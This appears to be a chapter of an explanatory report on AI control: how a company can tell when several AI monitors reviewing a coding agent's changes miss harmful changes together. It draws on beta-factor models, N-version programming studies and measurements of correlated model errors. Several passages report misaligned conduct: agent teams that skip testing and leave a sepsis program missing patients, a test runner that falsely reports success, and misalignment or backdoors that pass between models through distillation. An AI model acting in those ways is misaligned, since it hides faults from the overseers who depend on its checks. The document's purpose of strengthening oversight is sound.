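How many tests should be repeated after an update depends on whether people can tell what it changed. If an engineer alters three lines of the gate, a colleague can read them and repeat the tests they might affect. If a supplier replaces the monitor's model, nobody can read the changes that way, so the company should discard the old results and run the full set of tests again. The update may change both the model's behaviour and how well those tests predict it. If peralice's result is right, a test that the model had been told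 about would have predicted its ordinary behaviour fairly well for Fable 5.1 but badly for Fable 5.2, the next version of the same model.

The company may be able to keep the old model running during the new tests. It can also have both models score the agent's changes for a few weeks and send the reviewer any change that only one of them flags. This is an easy way to find new misses, but it won't reveal harmful changes that both models miss. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the company could lower the threshold from 70 to 50 until the tests finish, though this would cause more false alarms.

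Some updates shouldn't wait for full testing. If a patch closes a known hole in the sandbox's kernel, the old version is probably riskier than a patched one that the company has barely tested. The company could install the patch at once and then repeat its harmless escape attempts, keeping the agent away from the ledger until they are finished.

The company may also need to stop trusting the monitor even if the monitor hasn't changed, because a new coding agent may make different kinds of mistakes, or new work may require knowledge the monitor lacks. If a harmful change gets past the monitor and resembles those in the test, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the change is of a kind the test didn't include, the bound never applied to such changes, and the company needs new test cases before it relies on the monitor for them again.

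In the safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

Gradual changes may not trigger any of these reviews, so approval also needs an end date. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case cover a fixed period of use, with a new assessment before any extension, and that auditors withdraw approval sooner if evidence defeats the case. If the payments company only writes the end date in a calendar, missing the date is a silent, fail-open failure, because the monitor goes on scoring changes as before. The gate could instead check the date itself and hold every change for review once the date has passed. One reviewer would then face 400 changes a week, which would soon prompt someone to arrange the new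 tests.

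## Whether safeguards fail independently

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, one option is to use several, which engineers call *defence in depth*. A harmful change that gets past one safeguard still has to get past the next. The payments company might buy a second monitor, have both read every change, and send the reviewer anything that either one flags. If each monitor misses 5% of harmful changes, and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of harmful changes get past both.

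This is correct only if the monitors fail independently. The second must miss 5% of the changes that the first one missed, just as it misses 5% of the others. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the changes that fool one monitor also tend to fool the other, the last term is more than 5%. If they always do, it is 100% and the second monitor adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about techniques for aligning AI. It compares seven techniques against seven failure modes to see how much the techniques' failures overlap.

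The company also can't multiply the miss rates of its monitor and its reviewer, because the reviewer never sees the changes that the monitor misses.

Multiplying miss rates can make a little evidence look like a lot. By the rule of three, a monitor that passes 60 tests without a miss probably has a miss rate below 5%. If two monitors both pass the same 60 tests, multiplying their 5% limits gives 0.25%, but the company would need 1,200 tests of the pair without a miss to show that directly. It is assuming independence instead of running the other 1,140 tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. A rate of 0.25% is much easier to test, so the payments company could check it.

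### The beta-factor model

Engineers who work on physical safety systems have long dealt with common-cause failures, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led this work and that the first guideline on modelling such failures dates from 1975. The usual method is now the *beta-factor model*. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute its wide use to its inclusion in the safety standard IEC 61508.

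The model divides each safeguard's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that defeat both safeguards, and the rest are independent. If each safeguard has a miss rate m, then

joint miss rate = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m = 0.05 and β = 0.2, shared causes make both monitors miss 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of changes. Both also miss another (0.05 × 0.8)² = 0.16% by coincidence. The total is 1.16%, more than four times the 0.25% expected if the monitors failed independently. The simplest version of the model, described in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, leaves out coincidental misses and would give 1%.

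The table assumes that the agent makes 10 harmful changes every 25 weeks and that each monitor misses 5% of them.

| β | Changes that both monitors miss | Average time between such misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 19 years |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 7 years |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 4 years |
| 0.6 | 3.04% | 19 months |
| 1 | 5% | 1 year |

A third monitor with the same weakness hardly helps. If β is 0.2 and the shared causes make all three monitors miss, the joint miss rate falls only from 1.16% to 1.01%, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 1%. Halving β to 0.1 would reduce the joint miss rate more than adding a dozen monitors would.

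Physical equipment has the same problem. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* works through an example with two redundant disks. The chance that the system fails within a year is 0.0016, but an engineer who ignored shared causes of failure would calculate 0.0003.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. This method, called *N-version programming*, relies on the teams making different mistakes.

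Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others. A program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

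The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

One fault shows how this happened. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would almost certainly never have failed together. Two monitors could share a weakness in a similar way if both assumed that refunds are always whole cents.

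Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both. Because they used students and one small program, they don't claim that the result applies to all software. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures predict, not that it is useless.

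In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents built on a range of models. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson didn't think ambiguity had caused the shared faults in their experiment.

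The new experiment also gives the best argument for redundancy. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times on average. Voting prevented two thirds of the failures, but if the programs had failed independently, the average for groups would have been below one. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, so the benefit depended heavily on which programs were in the group.

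### Models that make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on whether models fail together comes from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

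This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an estimate of β. It measures how often they were wrong in the same way, not how often one model's error coincides with another's. The payments company mostly needs the second figure, because a harmful change that both monitors pass does the same damage whatever their reasons for passing it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict, and found more overlap among more capable models. When the study used models as judges, each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the study controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model.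 A company that uses different models as agent and monitor may therefore still get a monitor that judges the agent's mistakes too leniently.

More recent measurements are closer to what the company needs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.6. If the payments company's monitors had the same β, adding the second one would cut the miss rate only from 5% to about 3%.

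The true β could be lower if some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Judges that correctly reject a wrong answer would be counted as making the same error, and this matters more when the judges make few errors. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels could distort their estimates. They also found that some pairs were hard for all the leading models, which explained part of the correlation but not all. It makes little difference to the company whether two monitors miss a change because they think alike or because the change is hard to judge.

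Several studies convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on labelling how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But the human labellers were much more independent by the same measure, equivalent to between about 4 and 6 independent judges.

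An average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of maths problems, and all of them were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted a little over 2%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that a company with several monitors should count how often all of them miss the same change, rather than estimate it from correlations between pairs.

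### Where shared mistakes come from

Large models learn from much of the same public text, so a popular but mistaken explanation of currency rounding could lead several of them to make the same error. Shared training text is a plausible cause of shared errors, but it is hard for outsiders to test because developers seldom publish their training data. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation but could not identify its cause.

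Models can also be related more directly through *distillation*, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student will copy some of the teacher's mistakes, and it may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher to be obsessed with, say, cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

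*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that capabilities and back doors can spread in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. In one test, a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit a teacher's misalignment from data that contains nothing misaligned. If the payments company's monitor learned from the outputs of the agent's model, reading the training data wouldn't show whether the monitor had inherited the agent's tendencies.

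Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, and their theory relies on that shared start. *Beyond Owls* found no transfer of letter counting to a different base model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between two model families in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which studied models before their developers had turned them into chat assistants, found that teacher and student don't need to share their starting weights, training text, size or design. It also contradicts the claim that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added weights. For now, the risk seems greatest when the agent and the monitor are versions of the same base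 model, but using different base models doesn't rule it out.

Safeguards can also fail together because they share a supplier. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on another. The effect is fairly small, but a benchmark can't measure everything a supplier's models have in common. A single bad update, stolen administrator account or training accident could affect the payments company's agent and both its monitors at once.

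The safeguards may also share a component other than a model. The test runner that reports success without running any tests would mislead two monitors even if they came from unrelated companies.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

The beta-factor model assumes that each safeguard works as well in a group as it does alone. But people often do less in a group because others could act, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found something similar in AI agents.

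Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, eight coders and a project manager, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

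With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three differences statistically explained 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the models. People usually want an agent to follow instructions and stay within its assigned task, but here that meant nobody dealt with the most serious problem.

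The size of the effect is hard to predict. Two of the five models showed gaps of only about 1 and 5 points on the sepsis task. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gaps less well on that task.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's code didn't reliably work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a single agent that was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it.

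These agents were building software, not monitoring other agents, and all of them were Claude models. But if monitors behave similarly, a monitor that knows another will check the same change may have a higher miss rate than the company measured when testing it alone. If each monitor's miss rate rose from 5% to 10% and β stayed at 0.2, the joint miss rate would rise from 1.16% to 2.64%. The company can avoid some of this risk by not telling either monitor about the other. It should also test them in the arrangement it plans to use.

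### What each remedy makes independent

Asking the same model twice with different instructions is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but it achieves little. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems and took majority votes among the solutions. With five solutions from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently. Mixing models raised this to 44%, while varying the prompts made almost no difference.

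The company has three better options, each of which deals with different shared causes.

| Remedy | What it makes more independent | What the safeguards may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model families | Errors that come from one developer's training | Public training text, hard cases and false inputs | Another supplier to test and trust, and more false alarms |
| Different evidence | Errors that come from a false or incomplete input | A wrong idea of what counts as harmful | Building and maintaining another source, which may report late |
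| Different owners | Fraud, stolen credentials and one team's wrong settings | Honest mistakes that any team might make | Slower decisions, and outside access to code and data |

Evidence is mixed on whether models from different families make less correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models on their main benchmark. The correlation was 0.40 among Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies. Between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), it was only 0.07.

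A weaker second monitor may therefore be more useful than a stronger one. If two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂ and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two strong monitors that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.56 (the average among the GPT, Claude and Grok judges), would together miss about 2.9%. If the company replaced one with a weaker monitor that misses 15% but has a correlation of only 0.07 with the other, the new pair would together miss about 1.3%. The weaker monitor would probably raise more false alarms, though, and these would overlap less with the other monitor's. Even two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless changes would together flag nearly 2% if their false alarms were independent, nearly doubling the number of harmless changes the reviewer has to read.

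The company shouldn't choose a pair of models by a general measure of how different they are. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that common measures of this kind largely reflect how capable the models are. Most of the apparent links between diversity and better voting results were no longer reliable after accounting for capability.

Checks that use different evidence probably offer more protection, at least against mistakes about money. A program that compares the refunds paid with the refunds owed doesn't analyze the agent's code, so a misleading comment or an unfamiliar rounding method in that code doesn't affect its result. The judges in the studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Kohli all saw the same material, so their correlations don't show how much it would help to use different evidence. The program can detect a wrong refund only after the refund has been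 calculated, so the company would have to run the program on a copy of recent transactions before the change goes live, or hold payments until it finishes. If the same engineer wrote the rounding rule for both the refunds and the check, and got it wrong, the check would pass and customers would still get the wrong amount.

Separate owners protect mainly against people who misuse their access. If one administrator controls both monitors, that person can switch off both, however different the models are. Separate organisations can still make the same honest mistakes, as happened at Knight and Leveson's two universities. But a separate owner may be more willing to object. When Srinivasan and colleagues had teams of agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, they gave some teams an ethics lead from outside the usual chain of delegation. Those teams scored higher on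 ethics than a single agent did, though the paper reports this in detail for only one model. This is only indirect evidence about ownership, because the ethics lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team.

Since each remedy leaves some causes in place, the company should measure how often the safeguards still fail together. It can plant 300 harmful changes and record which ones each safeguard misses. If each of two monitors misses 15 and their failures are independent, fewer than one change should get past both on average. If four get past both, β is about 0.24, though with so few misses the true value could easily be half or double that.

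The four changes are more useful than the estimate. If all of them involve currency conversion, a third monitor of the same kind would probably miss them too, but an engineer could write a test for conversions in an afternoon. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software in 1986. They pointed out that, as well as using redundancy, hardware designers look for causes that could make every copy fail and change the design to remove them.
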